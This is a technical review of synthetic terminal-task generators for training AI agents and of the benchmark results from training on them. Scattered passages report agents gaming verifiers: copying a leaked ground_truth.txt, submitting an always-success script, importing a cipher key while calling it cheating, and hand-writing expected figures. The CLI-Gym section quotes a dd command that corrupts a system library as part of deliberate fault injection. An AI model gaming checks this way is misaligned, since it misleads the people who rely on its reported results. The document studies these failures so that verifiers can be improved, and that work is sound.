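Gandhi and colleagues conclude that "simple RL succeeds when environments scale". Their main experiments support the success of simple RL better than the importance of scale. They trained each model on the full collection and did not compare that with training on a smaller part, such as a tenth of the tasks, so the results can't show how much the number of tasks mattered. The tasks also don't fully explain the weak transfer, since Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, used the same collection with a different training recipe and raised a newer 9B model from 20.5% to 28.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

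### Why the agents failed

The best model solved 12 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in five attempts. Gandhi and colleagues examined the 77 it never solved. In 30 of them (39%), the model kept repeating the same sequence of commands. In 20 (26%), it used up its turns. Eleven tasks showed both problems, so 39 had at least one. In the other 38, the model stopped early with a wrong answer, often in a specialised field such as code-breaking or bioinformatics.

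These early failures suggest that the model lacked knowledge that the generated tasks could not supply. It solved none of the 11 tasks in mathematics, machine learning and model training. It also solved only one of nine in system administration, which is much closer to the tasks it had practised. It did best in software engineering, solving six of 26. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the model was strong at system administration and lacked only scientific knowledge.

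To study the loops, Gandhi and colleagues measured command diversity, the number of distinct commands issued after the first error divided by the total number issued after it. An agent that repeats only two distinct commands across ten attempts has a diversity of 0.2. Successful attempts averaged 0.49 and looping failures averaged 0.18. They take this as a sign that exploring alternatives after an error is crucial.

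The comparison is partly circular because the researchers had already classed the second group as looping, so its diversity was bound to be low. The ratio also tends to fall as an attempt gets longer, because a long attempt has more chances to repeat a command. A fairer comparison would include all failures and compare attempts of similar length.

Yao and colleagues provide better evidence, from a different model's attempts at four benchmarks. They tested how well simple features of an attempt separate successes from failures, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). The share of near-duplicate commands scored 0.631, and a related measure of command diversity scored 0.615. Repetition therefore does help predict failure, but only weakly by itself.

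They also tried to reduce repetition by penalising, during training, any turn in which both the command and its output closely resembled those of an earlier turn. The model repeated itself less and its average score rose. When they rewarded the model for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but did no better, even though checking had predicted success slightly better than repetition had. These results make it more plausible that loops cause some failures, rather than only occurring when an agent is already failing.

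The Endless Terminals set-up may have contributed to the loops. Training attempts lasted at most 16 turns, while Terminal-Bench attempts could last 64, so the model was not trained on long tasks. When a test attempt exceeded the model's context window, the agent program replaced the history with a list of past commands. The list left out the commands' output, so the model may have rerun commands to get it back. Gandhi and colleagues did not test this explanation. For comparison, they cite a score of 42.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, with a different agent program and a limit of 200 turns.

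Endless Terminals suggests, as one improvement, giving partial credit according to how many tests pass. Yao and colleagues tried this on another set of generated tasks, basing half of the reward on the share of tests passed and half on passing them all. When they started from a model with narrow imitation training, scores rose on similar tasks but fell on outside benchmarks, apparently because the agent had learned to satisfy some of the tests and stop. The problem eased when they started from a model with broader training.

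### Exact answers and artificial requests

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks look more like programming-contest problems than the messy requests people make of AI assistants. A real user might ask why the server has been slow and expect the assistant to decide what to measure. The capacity task instead specifies the input, the output file and the form of the report. Automatic tests encourage this style because the instruction has to mention every detail the tests check.

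Bradway and colleagues audited 120 tasks from their reproduction and found that 99% had at least one test that required an exact piece of text. Three model judges gave the tasks an average of 1.07 out of 5 for independence from a particular format and 2.54 for having non-trivial solutions. These scores may be unfair to the original collection, because so few tasks in the reproduction passed the checks that the full pipeline would probably have thrown out most of the 120.

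*Terminal-World* (2026), which presents a rival generator, assesses Endless Terminals more favourably. Its three model judges gave Endless Terminals an average of 2.92 for verifier robustness, the same as Terminal-World's own tasks. On "terminal nativeness", roughly whether a task belongs in a terminal at all, Endless Terminals scored 2.32 and Terminal-World 2.69. The two assessments are compatible, because a test that demands exact text is hard to pass with a wrong answer but also restricts the form the task can take.

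### The ceiling set by the solver

The other limitation Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge is that the filter caps task difficulty. The pipeline discards any task that o3 fails in all 16 attempts, whether the task is broken or sound but too hard for o3. Reflection, which also filtered out tasks that its solvers repeatedly failed, similarly concedes that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible.

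The cap on difficulty is gradual. If o3's 16 attempts are independent, a sound task that o3 solves 1% of the time has a 15% chance of being kept, one that it solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance, and one that it always solves is certain to be kept. The filter therefore removes many hard tasks that o3 can occasionally solve, which tilts the collection towards easy ones.

The trained agent can't practise on problems that o3 never solved, but it can still become more reliable than o3. For example, it could learn to solve a task every time when o3 solved it only once in 16 attempts. The three models in the paper were far from reaching the limit set by o3, since even the best failed 41% of the held-out tasks after training, but the limit matters more for stronger models.

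A better solver would raise the maximum difficulty by solving some of the tasks that are now discarded, but it would not make the remaining ones any harder. Gandhi and colleagues suggest self-play, in which a model writes tasks slightly beyond its own ability and learns to solve them. *SETA* (2026), which describes a later generator, lists Endless Terminals as having no adaptive difficulty. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that several newer methods adjust the tasks as the agent improves so that they stay near the limit of what it can do.

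### What the filter lets through

The filter has no upper limit on success, so it doesn't remove tasks that are too easy. The final tests must fail in the starting state, but that only shows that the task isn't already done. A task that asks for an empty file with a given name would pass every stage, and o3 would solve it 16 times out of 16. The capacity task isn't much harder. Its log has only 12 samples, so an agent could print the whole table, work out the answers by reading it and write the report with one more command.

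Of the tasks that Gandhi and colleagues kept, o3 solved roughly half on all 16 attempts. The pipeline could have used these results to remove those tasks, but that might have been a mistake, because o3's record is a poor guide to whether a task is too easy for a much smaller model in training. Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters, began with a success rate of only 4.0% on the held-out tasks and probably needed easy training tasks to earn any reward at all.

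A solver can also pass a task because the task's tests are weak. Yao and colleagues describe two defective tasks from another generated collection. In one, the formula in the instructions gives 0.664799, but the test requires 0.664815. Any agent that follows the instructions fails, so a solvability filter would probably remove the task. In the other, the agent had to write a C++ program that computes the best path for a backup. The agent's program kept timing out, so it found the answer with a Python script. It received full marks because the test checked only that a C++ program existed and that the answer was correct. A solvability filter would keep this task, and training on it would reward the shortcut.

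By 2026, many of the Endless Terminals tasks were too easy for newer models. Ivison and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, 250 tasks from the collection. The model solved 92% on the first attempt and 95% within eight attempts.

They also measured how many extra rollouts easy tasks add to training. Their method, a variant of GRPO, gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed, so their program discarded such groups and generated more until it had a full batch of 256 rollouts, 32 for each of eight tasks. By the end of training on Endless Terminals, the 9B model solved so many tasks on every attempt that each step required nearly 1,800 rollouts, about seven times the batch size. PPO doesn't discard these groups automatically, but once its critic predicts success on a task, another success changes the model very little.

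## Terminal-Task-Gen and TMAX-13K: tasks composed from lists of skills

Endless Terminals leaves most of each task to a language model, while later generators specify more of it in advance. Terminal-Task-Gen, which Pi and colleagues at Nvidia published in February 2026, asks a model to combine several named skills in one task. TMAX-13K, a collection of 13,565 tasks that Ivison and colleagues first released in June 2026 and have since revised, builds on the same lists of skills and adds further choices. Training on tasks from either generator improved small models, but the reasons are less clear. Ivison and colleagues used a language-model judge to check their original verifiers and found that most would pass work that did not meet the instructions.

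### Combining skills

Pi and colleagues divided terminal work into nine domains, such as security, data processing and file operations, and listed primitive skills for each. A primitive skill is one operation that a larger job might need, such as parsing a JSON file, managing file permissions or searching a graph to find which software packages depend on one another. To generate each task, they prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to combine three to five skills from one domain in an original way. A data-processing task might require the agent to parse sensor logs, fill gaps by interpolation and check the result against a schema.

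The model writes the instruction, the input files and the tests in a single reply, and gives each test a weight so that a grader can give partial credit. According to the prompt, the task should be hard to solve but easy to check, and must not include any code or method that would give away the solution.

Pi and colleagues built nine base images with each domain's common software already installed, such as pandas and scikit-learn for data science, so the model does not write a container definition. The prompt includes the image's definition to show what the agent will have. The prebuilt images avoid the rounds of container repair in Endless Terminals and require storing nine images instead of thousands. They probably also make the systems less varied, because all tasks in a domain start with the same installed software and differ mainly in their files.

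Terminal-Task-Gen has neither reference solutions nor a solvability filter, so a task with a wrong expected answer can stay in the collection.

### Training on DeepSeek's attempts

DeepSeek-V3.2 also attempted the tasks, and Pi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate the transcripts of its attempts. Qwen3-8B rose from 2.5% to 13.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 14B model from 4.0% to 20.2%, and the 32B model from 3.4% to 27.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.2%.

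Not all the transcripts came from composed tasks. Nearly half came from existing problems in mathematics, programming and bug fixing, which the researchers adapted for the terminal with a line such as an instruction to save the answer in a file. Others came from "seed-based" tasks, in which the model rewrote an existing problem as a terminal task with its own data and tests. Training Qwen3-8B on each source separately gave these results:

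| Source of the transcripts | Transcripts | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted existing problems | 226,313 | 9.7% ± 2.1 |
| Seed-based tasks | 124,366 | 6.2% ± 1.9 |
| Skill-based tasks | 139,841 | 12.4% ± 2.4 |
| Seed-based and skill-based | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| All sources | 490,520 | 13.0% ± 2.2 |

A model trained on only the skill-based tasks, which made up 29% of the transcripts, scored within a point of one trained on the full mixture. This supports the skill lists as a source of tasks, but it doesn't show that combining skills helped. The seed-based tasks also covered different subjects, and the researchers did not train a model on single-skill tasks.

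Pi and colleagues also tested whether to discard failed attempts. Qwen3-8B scored 5.1% when trained only on transcripts that passed the tests, 6.7% when trained only on those in which DeepSeek finished, and 12.4% when trained on all of them. They suggest that failed attempts are useful because they contain realistic errors and recoveries.

The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Only 83,448 transcripts were successful, less than a third of the total, and scores rose with more data in the researchers' scaling tests. A fairer test would have compared the successes with a random sample of 83,448 transcripts from the full set. On the adapted problems, removing unfinished attempts discarded only 13% of the transcripts and made no significant difference, which also suggests that quantity matters. Selecting successes probably favoured easier tasks as well, and some of the "failures"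 may have been correct work that a faulty test rejected. The experiment therefore supports keeping failed transcripts more strongly than it supports the idea that models learn from failure itself.

For shell skills in particular, the benchmark's categories offer little evidence:

| Category | Tasks | 8B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | 9 | 13.3% → 22.2% | 6.7% → 28.9% | 6.7% → 31.1% |
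| File operations | 4 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 5.0% |

The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each task. If that is right, the 8B model went from six successes to ten in 45 attempts at system administration. It failed all 20 attempts at file operations, one of the nine training domains, both before and after training. Across the whole benchmark, it gained 47 successes, four of them in system administration.

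Pi and colleagues call the 32B model's scores of 60% in data querying and 50% in model training "a profound leap in functional utility". The data querying category contains one task, and model training contains four.

### Nine choices for each TMAX task

TMAX-13K takes its domains, skill types and primitive skills from the lists that Pi and colleagues wrote. Ivison and colleagues added six more choices, or axes, and had Gemini 3 Pro write a task for each combination. One axis is the requester's persona, such as an engineer investigating an alert at three in the morning. Another is the programming language. Two more set the difficulty. One of these ranges from a few shell commands to a workflow of 30 to 60 commands, and the other from Bash alone to a mixture of Bash, code and system services.

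The fixture axis can add something other than plain text, such as an image, a recording, a video, a compiled program or a group of connected services. The agent reads only text, so it has to use command-line tools to transcribe the recording or extract frames from the video.

A domain with 30 primitive skills has 27,405 possible sets of four. The fixture, the verifier and the two difficulty axes together have 420 combinations, so one domain allows more than 11 million specifications, even before counting the choices of persona and language. This number exaggerates the real variety, since two tasks with different personas can require the same commands.

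The last axis is the type of verifier:

| Verifier | What the agent's work must do | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Match a reference output | Nothing adjustable |
| Metric threshold | Reach a mark, such as 95% accuracy or a 1.3-fold speed-up | A higher mark |
| Adversarial corpus | Block every malicious input and accept every harmless one | More inputs |
| Fuzz equivalence | Give the same output as a reference program on random inputs | More or stranger inputs |
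| Multi-protocol | Run a service that answers real web, mail or other requests | More protocols or conditions |

Ivison and colleagues call the last four types graded verifiers because a designer can adjust how demanding they are. These verifiers also avoid the main complaint about Endless Terminals, which is that nearly every task requires an exact piece of text. For example, an input filter for a website can take many forms and still block the attacks.

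The researchers chose not to test whether each task was solvable. The training program instead discards any group of rollouts that all receive the same reward. The 9B model failed every attempt in roughly 40% of groups. Skipping the test saves the expense of a stronger solver and does not limit task difficulty, but training uses rollouts on tasks that may be impossible.

### Measuring balance

A random choice of domain should spread the tasks evenly, and Ivison and colleagues measured how evenly with a balance score:

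$$\text{Balance} = \frac{\exp(H)}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of categories and $p_i$ is the share of tasks in category $i$. The entropy $H$ is larger when the tasks are more spread out across categories. The exponential of $H$ is the number of equal-sized categories that would have the same entropy.

Suppose there are four categories and a collection divides its tasks equally between two of them. Then $H = \log 2$, $\exp(H) = 2$, and the balance is 2/4 = 0.5. For a second collection with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, $H$ is about 0.94 and $\exp(H)$ about 2.56, so the balance is 0.64. The second collection scores higher, even though one category dominates it, because it has tasks in all four categories.

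Across nine domains, TMAX-13K scores 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. Endless Terminals scores 0.481, equivalent to an even spread over about 4.3 domains. SWE-Smith, a collection of bugs in software projects, scores 0.146, equivalent to 1.3 domains. The measure favours TMAX-13K because its generator drew tasks evenly from the same nine domains that the score counts. An even spread also does not match real use, since people do not ask agents for security work and scientific computing equally often.

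### Weak verifiers and leaked answers

A verifier is too weak if it passes work that doesn't meet the instructions. An answer leak is a file or sentence the agent can read that contains the expected result. Both let an agent earn reward without doing the required work, and a leaked answer also makes a task more likely to pass a solvability filter.

Yao and colleagues give examples from TMAX before its revision. One task asked for a C program that uses inotify, a Linux feature that reports changes to files, to watch a directory for new log files. The verifier checked that a process with the right name was running and that the totals in its output were correct. It did not check that the program was written in C or used inotify, so a short script with the same name could pass.

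In another task, the agent had to recover the text of a news ticker from a video. It extracted the frames and tried to read them, but its text had a similarity of 0.368 to the correct version, below the pass mark of 0.85. It had already found a readable file called `ground_truth.txt`, so it copied the contents and received full marks.

A third task supplied a program that compares software versions and required a Bash replacement that behaved the same way. The program was broken and reported success on every comparison the agent tried. The agent noticed this and submitted a script that always reports success, which the verifier accepted.

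Some verifiers also rejected correct solutions. One instruction told the agent to make a web server listen on `127.0.0.1:8080`. The verifier searched the configuration for the text `listen 8080;`, so it rejected the agent's `listen 127.0.0.1:8080;`.

Ivison and colleagues adopted a set of eight labels that Yao and colleagues had devised for such faults. They had GPT-5.6 Sol assign one to each of their original 14,601 tasks and then repair the three most common faults:

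| Label | Tasks | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 repaired |
| Answer leaked | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 repaired |
| No fault found | 1,125 | 7.7% | All kept unchanged |
| Instruction and verifier conflict | 441 | 3.0% | 432 repaired |
| Other faults | 283 | 1.9% | All dropped |

These shares depend heavily on the judge. Yao and colleagues earlier used GPT-5.4 to judge 14,399 TMAX tasks, apparently almost the same collection, and found that 40.4% had weak verifiers and 35.8% had no fault. A newer model may detect more real defects, or it may apply a stricter standard for verifiers.

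Yao and colleagues also gave 120 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 without revealing GPT-5.4's labels. The two models chose the same label for only 22.5% of them, partly because a task can have several faults. They agreed much more often on whether a task had any fault. Claude also found faults in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labelled defective, but it agreed on only six of the 15 labelled sound. GPT-5.4's "sound" labels therefore seem less reliable than its "defective" ones, and the low figure of 7.7% may be closer to the truth than 35.8%.

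### What repair and filtering changed

To repair a task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a stricter verifier or removed the leaked answer from the container. Repaired tasks make up 92% of the final collection. Ivison and colleagues then spot-checked that containers could be built with the required software, but did not rerun the audit. The share of verifiers that are still too weak is therefore unknown.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on the unrepaired and repaired collections. The model scored 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without this training, 27.3% after training on the unrepaired tasks, and 29.6% after training on the repaired ones. Each score has a standard error of between one and two points, so the 2.3-point gain from repair has a standard error of about 2.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

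Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of 100 tasks on which small models score higher, provides better evidence that repair helps. Repair raised the score from 59.8% to 65.6%, a gain of slightly more than two standard errors. However, for each training run the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored highest on this same benchmark, which tends to inflate the results.

Yao and colleagues discarded defective tasks instead of repairing them, and also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. Their 8B model averaged 12.5% on four terminal benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 19.4% after training on the filtered tasks. Training on 3,500 random tasks from the unfiltered collection gave 17.7%, about three-quarters of the gain, even though most of those tasks were defective. The filtered run also penalised repeated commands, which may account for part of the difference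 between the two runs.

Results on other models look more favourable to filtering. Yao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 2B to 27B parameters on the filtered tasks, less than 30% of the total, and compared them with the original TMAX models, which were trained on the full collection. Gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were on average 30% larger with the filtered tasks. However, Yao and colleagues took the TMAX scores from the earlier paper and ran their own containers on different infrastructure. Ivison and colleagues report that infrastructure can noticeably change a score, for instance because slow software installation makes more attempts run out of time.

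An agent can still take shortcuts after training on repaired tasks. Ivison and colleagues did a light check of their 9B model's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but imported the key from the cipher's own code. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, created empty substitutes and wrote the expected figures by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The researchers did not run the same check on the untrained model, so the behaviour may not have come from the training.

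### Thirteen datasets and one training recipe

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the models, agent programs and training methods differ. Ivison and colleagues removed most of these differences by training Qwen3.5-9B on 13 datasets with the same recipe. They could not include Terminal-Task-Gen because Nvidia had released transcripts but no environments for reinforcement learning.

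For six of the datasets, they also measured the domain balance and how often Gemini 3 Flash solved a task on its first attempt:

| Training dataset | Solved by Gemini 3 Flash | Domain balance | Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalTraj | 54% | 0.363 | 15.9% ± 1.1 |
| TermiGen | 57% | 0.646 | 21.2% ± 1.2 |
| CLI-Gym | 41% | 0.283 | 24.6% ± 1.6 |
| SWE-Smith | 54% | 0.146 | 27.3% ± 1.5 |
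| Endless Terminals | 92% | 0.481 | 28.4% ± 1.6 |
| TMAX-13K | 49% | 0.997 | 29.6% ± 1.8 |

The untrained model scored 20.5% ± 1.7. The margins are standard errors. The paper labels TermiGen's difficulty figures "Terminal Gen", which appears to be the same dataset.

TMAX-13K has the highest score, but it leads Endless Terminals by only 1.2 points, about one task in the benchmark, and the standard error of that difference is 2.4 points. Eight of the 13 datasets gave scores between 26.5% and 29.6%, too close to rank reliably. The standard errors come from repeated tests of each trained model, so they leave out variation between training runs. That variation could be large, as Ivison and colleagues often saw training collapse after 300 steps. The comparison can still separate the best datasets from the worst. TerminalTraj appears to have made the model worse, while the 7.9-point gain from Endless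 Terminals is more than three standard errors.

Difficulty for Gemini 3 Flash did not predict these results. CLI-Gym, which makes tasks by changing a working system, was the hardest of the six datasets but came fourth, while Endless Terminals was by far the easiest and came second. As with o3, a stronger model's success rate is a poor guide to what a 9B model can still learn from. Because the recipe replaces groups in which every rollout succeeds, easy tasks require extra rollouts but do not necessarily lower the final score. If the researchers had given each dataset the same number of rollouts instead of the same number of updates, Endless Terminals might have done worse.

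Balance did not predict the results either. SWE-Smith is almost entirely software engineering and has the lowest balance of the six, yet it scored within about one standard error of TMAX-13K. Narrow training may work because training on some skills also improves others, as an experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests. They divided their filtered TMAX tasks into eight groups by skill and trained on some or all of the groups. On about 300 held-out tasks from every group, training on all eight raised the success rate from 32.3% to 53.9%, and training on four raised it to 53.6%. Training on only the debugging and system tasks, about 800 in total, raised it to 49.2%. It also raised success on data tasks from 29.2% to 47.7%, although the model had not trained on any.

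Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes general habits, such as inspecting files before acting and abandoning an approach that has failed, and adds few new skills. Other results from Ivison and colleagues fit this explanation. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote its own set of 3,100 tasks, training on them raised its score to 27.3%, although the tasks can't have contained much the model didn't know. Training on TMAX-13K also raised its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 72.2% to 93.3% with a terminal available. The trained model had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems.

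A task's appearance was also a poor guide to its training value. Bradway and colleagues' judges gave tasks from their reproduction of Endless Terminals almost the lowest possible score for independence from a fixed format, yet the original collection is among the best for training. Their criticism may still hold for Unix competence, because a Terminal-Bench score is weak evidence of it.

Verifier quality looks more promising as a guide to training results. Yao and colleagues applied GPT-5.4's audit to three collections and found no fault in 3.3% of TerminalTraj tasks, 10.1% of TermiGen tasks and 35.8% of the original TMAX tasks. Training on them led to scores of 15.9%, 21.2% and 27.3%, respectively. Neither difficulty nor balance matches the order of scores as closely across the six datasets, but three collections are too few to establish a rule, and these differ in many other ways.

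### Reflection's stricter filter

Reflection considered open-source terminal tasks for training its Beam model but concluded that they "did not meet our quality bar", so it used tasks from vendors and from its own generator instead. The company does not name the collections it examined or say how many tasks failed.

The rejection is compatible with the good results from open datasets because Beam, with 501 billion parameters in total, is far larger than the models in those experiments. The benefit of TMAX-13K already shrinks at a much smaller size. The dataset raised the 4B model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 15.5% to 24.6%, but the 27B model's score only from 43.6% to 43.9%. A strong model solves more of the tasks on every attempt and is probably better at finding weaknesses in a verifier.

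Reflection's generator also works from lists. It starts from a web page or a sample of categories, and a model writes a task description with a chosen tone and level of detail. A low-detail request to merge two Git branches takes a few informal sentences, while a high-detail one lists the required final state, the rules for resolving conflicts and the actions the agent must avoid. A coding agent then builds the environment and has ten rounds to pass the quality checks. To keep the collection varied, Reflection labels every task with up to 460 tags and removes near-duplicates.

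Reflection's filtering goes well beyond the TMAX audit. After running the reference solution and a script that does nothing, Reflection has a model make more than 15 further checks, such as whether the tests cover every requirement in the instructions. Human experts review a sample of the model's judgements. Another agent receives a list of known ways to cheat and tries to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection discards every task on which this agent succeeds. This tests the verifier more directly than asking a judge to read it, because a successful cheat proves that the weakness is real.

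Some of these judgements depend on what a task is for. Reflection treated it as a flaw when an agent could take apart a program it was only supposed to run and observe, but TMAX-13K includes compiled programs partly so that agents will examine them with a debugger.

During training, Reflection also used a judge to look for signs of cheating in attempts at terminal and software tasks that had passed their verifiers. The judge could reduce an attempt's correctness score to zero. The company had to update the judge's instructions during the run because the model kept finding new ways to cheat, even on tasks that had passed every earlier filter.

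## CLI-Gym and Environment Evolution: tasks made by changing an existing system

In Endless Terminals, Terminal-Task-Gen and TMAX-13K, a language model invents the files, the job and the expected answer, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the task. Other methods start from something that already works. In *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent breaks working software, and the task is to repair it. Two later methods, Environment Evolution and Recursive Synthesis, start from a complete, working task and make it harder.

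### Breaking a working system

Version control records every change to a project's code, so a researcher can make a programming task by undoing a bug fix and asking an agent to write it again. No such record exists for the rest of the system, such as its installed libraries and settings. Lin and colleagues therefore create new faults instead of looking for old ones:

1. The researchers install a Python project in a container and confirm that its unit tests pass. These are small automatic checks that the project's developers wrote.
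2. A language model receives 200 of the tests, one to three suggested kinds of damage, and the titles of earlier tasks so that it doesn't repeat them. It writes a plan for breaking the system and picks up to 50 tests that should fail as a result.
3. An agent carries out the plan in the container, which takes about 15 minutes. It then records its commands as additions to the container's Dockerfile, so that the pipeline can rebuild the broken system.
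4. A script runs the selected tests again. If they all still pass, the pipeline discards the attempt.
5. A model turns the failures into a bug report that describes the symptoms but not the solution. The report may include a hint about where to look.

The solver must make the failing tests pass again. On average, a task starts with 20.4 failing tests and 29.6 passing ones. The passing tests can reveal when a repair breaks something else.

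One task damages two shared libraries, which are files of compiled code that many programs use. It starts from a container with pandas, a Python package for data analysis. The agent copies the libraries `libsqlite3` and `libz`, damages the copies and puts them in place of the originals. In simplified form, the command that damages `libz` is:

```
dd if=/dev/zero of=libz.so bs=1 count=24 seek=8 conv=notrunc
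```

This skips the first eight bytes of the file and writes zeros over the next 24. Those bytes are part of the header, which Linux reads to identify the file's type and the processor it suits. The file keeps its name and size, so a directory listing looks normal. But Python can no longer load the library, the pandas tests fail with import errors, and some basic Linux commands stop working. The solver has to trace the error to the damaged files and replace them, for example by reinstalling their packages, because editing the Python code won't help.

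Another agent tried to break pandas operations on numeric intervals by changing the system's locale, which sets regional conventions such as number formats, so that the comma and the decimal point swapped roles. The agent also added `sitecustomize.py`, a file that Python runs whenever it starts, although its instructions said to avoid that file as an obvious sign of sabotage. Such clues can make a task easier than its designers intended.

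### What the original state proves

The pipeline turned 4,066 plans into 1,655 tasks, using 2.3 billion tokens. The tasks come from 29 projects, each with its own base image, and take up 119 gigabytes in total, about half as much as the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pandas supplied 242 of the tasks, while three other projects supplied only two each.

The tests pass on the original system, which shows that they can be passed, but not that a solver can repair the broken system. The planning prompt suggests encrypting documents that are hard to obtain elsewhere. The agent is also told to delete Git records and package caches, because a solver could use them to restore the system too easily. When Ivison and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Flash on 250 of the tasks, it failed all eight attempts on 45% of them. Some of those tasks may be impossible rather than just hard.

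*CLI-Universe* (2026), which presents a rival generator, criticises methods of this kind for offering few guarantees about the quality of each task. Its own pipeline requires the tests to fail at the start and pass after an agent carries out a solution. CLI-Gym lacks the second check because it doesn't produce a reference repair.

The tests can also pass without a full repair. In the locale task, for instance, an agent might restore the number format only for Python and leave the rest of the system broken.

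### Training on 291 repairs

Lin and colleagues used strong language models to collect 417 successful attempts at the tasks. They removed 126 that took fewer than 20 steps or exploited leftovers such as cached Git information, and trained two Qwen3 models to imitate the remaining 291. Before this, they trained both models on about 48,000 transcripts of software-engineering work. They also tested each kind of training separately on Terminal-Bench 1.0:

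| Training transcripts | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 25.0% |
| Software engineering only | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| CLI-Gym only | 32.4% | 39.5% |
| Both | 38.9% | 46.1% |

The smaller model's total gain of 28.6 points therefore comes partly from the software-engineering transcripts. CLI-Gym added 16.8 of those points, which is still a large gain from 291 examples. With both kinds of training, the smaller model rose from 5.7% to 19.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the larger one from 18.1% to 31.0%.

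Variety seems to have helped, since scores rose steadily when the researchers drew transcripts from more projects but kept the total at 100. Hints helped only by making more tasks solvable. Without hints, the researchers collected 104 usable transcripts instead of 291, but training on 104 transcripts collected with hints gave almost the same score (22.8%) as training on the 104 collected without them (23.0%).

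Part of the gain probably came from better general habits. As the number of CLI-Gym transcripts grew, the share of tasks on which the 32B model got stuck repeating itself fell from 42.7% to 3.0%. Such loops were also a common cause of failure for the model trained on Endless Terminals, so avoiding them should help with many kinds of terminal work.

Comparisons with models from other papers are less reliable. *CLI-Universe* reports 33.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for its own 32B model and 19.5% for CLI-Gym's, but it ran its model in the agent program Terminus 2, while *CLI-Gym* used OpenHands. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 28.3% in Terminus 2 and only 13.9% in OpenHands.

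Reinforcement learning on the tasks has been less successful. In the comparison of 13 datasets by Ivison and colleagues, CLI-Gym improved the model less than most of the others did, and training collapsed in its later stages. Even so, *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the tasks among the training data for another project's coding model.

### How much of CLI-Gym tests the operating system

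Lin and colleagues describe their tasks as environment-intensive, meaning that most of the work is on the system rather than the code. Ivison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro assign each task to one of nine domains, and it put over 60% in software engineering. The collection's balance score is low, equivalent to an even spread over about 2.5 domains.

The label may understate how much the tasks involve the operating system. Every bug report is about failing tests in a Python project, so a judge could reasonably classify the pandas task as software engineering even though the fault is in a system library. A better classification would be based on the fault and the commands needed to repair it. Nobody appears to have applied the unix-ctf rubric to these tasks.

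CLI-Gym's tasks mostly cover the parts of Linux that a Python developer depends on, because a fault counts only if it makes a Python test fail. A broken backup schedule or a badly configured mail server would normally go unnoticed. The agent may also damage the project's own code, which produces an ordinary programming task. Still, CLI-Gym probably contains more system repair than the 60% figure suggests.

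### Environment Evolution: harder versions of a working task

CLI-Gym offers little control over difficulty apart from the hints. Some other methods use co-evolution, which creates new tasks based on the failures of the model being trained. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, published by a Tencent team in September 2026, argues that this ties the tasks to one model's weaknesses and leaves less material for new tasks as the model improves. Its method makes tasks harder without using feedback from the model.

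They describe the solution to a task as a sequence of $L$ steps. Step $i$ pairs a scenario $s_i$, the situation the agent faces, with a skill $k_i$ that it must apply. For a task with goal $g$, the difficulty of the whole sequence is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left[ \log \frac{1}{p(s_i \mid g)} + \log \frac{1}{p(k_i \mid s_i, g)} \right]$$

The probabilities measure how common each scenario and skill is in general, not how likely the model in training is to produce them. With base-2 logarithms, a step with a scenario probability of 1/4 and a skill probability of 1/8 contributes 2 + 3 = 5. Using a skill with a probability of 1/32 raises the contribution to 7. Adding a second step identical to the original instead brings the total to 10. Under this formula, a task therefore becomes harder with more steps, a rarer scenario or a rarer skill.

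The team suggests that an agent could estimate the probabilities by searching the web, but in their experiments they measure difficulty by how often strong models succeed. They use the formula mainly to explain why they chose these three kinds of change.

To produce the next generation of a task, a model writes out the current solution as a sequence and changes it in one of the three ways. A reviewer model checks the plan, and another model edits the environment. The new version is accepted only if the reference solution succeeds, a solution that does nothing fails, and a model finds no problems with the task's quality. If one kind of change doesn't work, the system tries the next, and it gives up only when all three have failed.

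Applying each kind of change once had these average effects on Claude Opus 5:

| Change | Success rate | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | −7.1 points | +9.4 |
| Different scenario | −4.7 points | +13.5 |
| Different skill | −4.0 points | +12.5 |

All three made the tasks harder. Adding steps increased the number of turns least, even though length in the formula means the number of turns a solver needs.

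The size of each change also mattered. When the system could alter only one step at a time, later generations sometimes undid earlier changes and success rates fluctuated. Letting it rewrite several consecutive steps drove the success rates of Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's Hy4 preview to zero within 15 generations. The team stopped there because it could no longer tell whether the next version was any harder.

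### Scheduling and results

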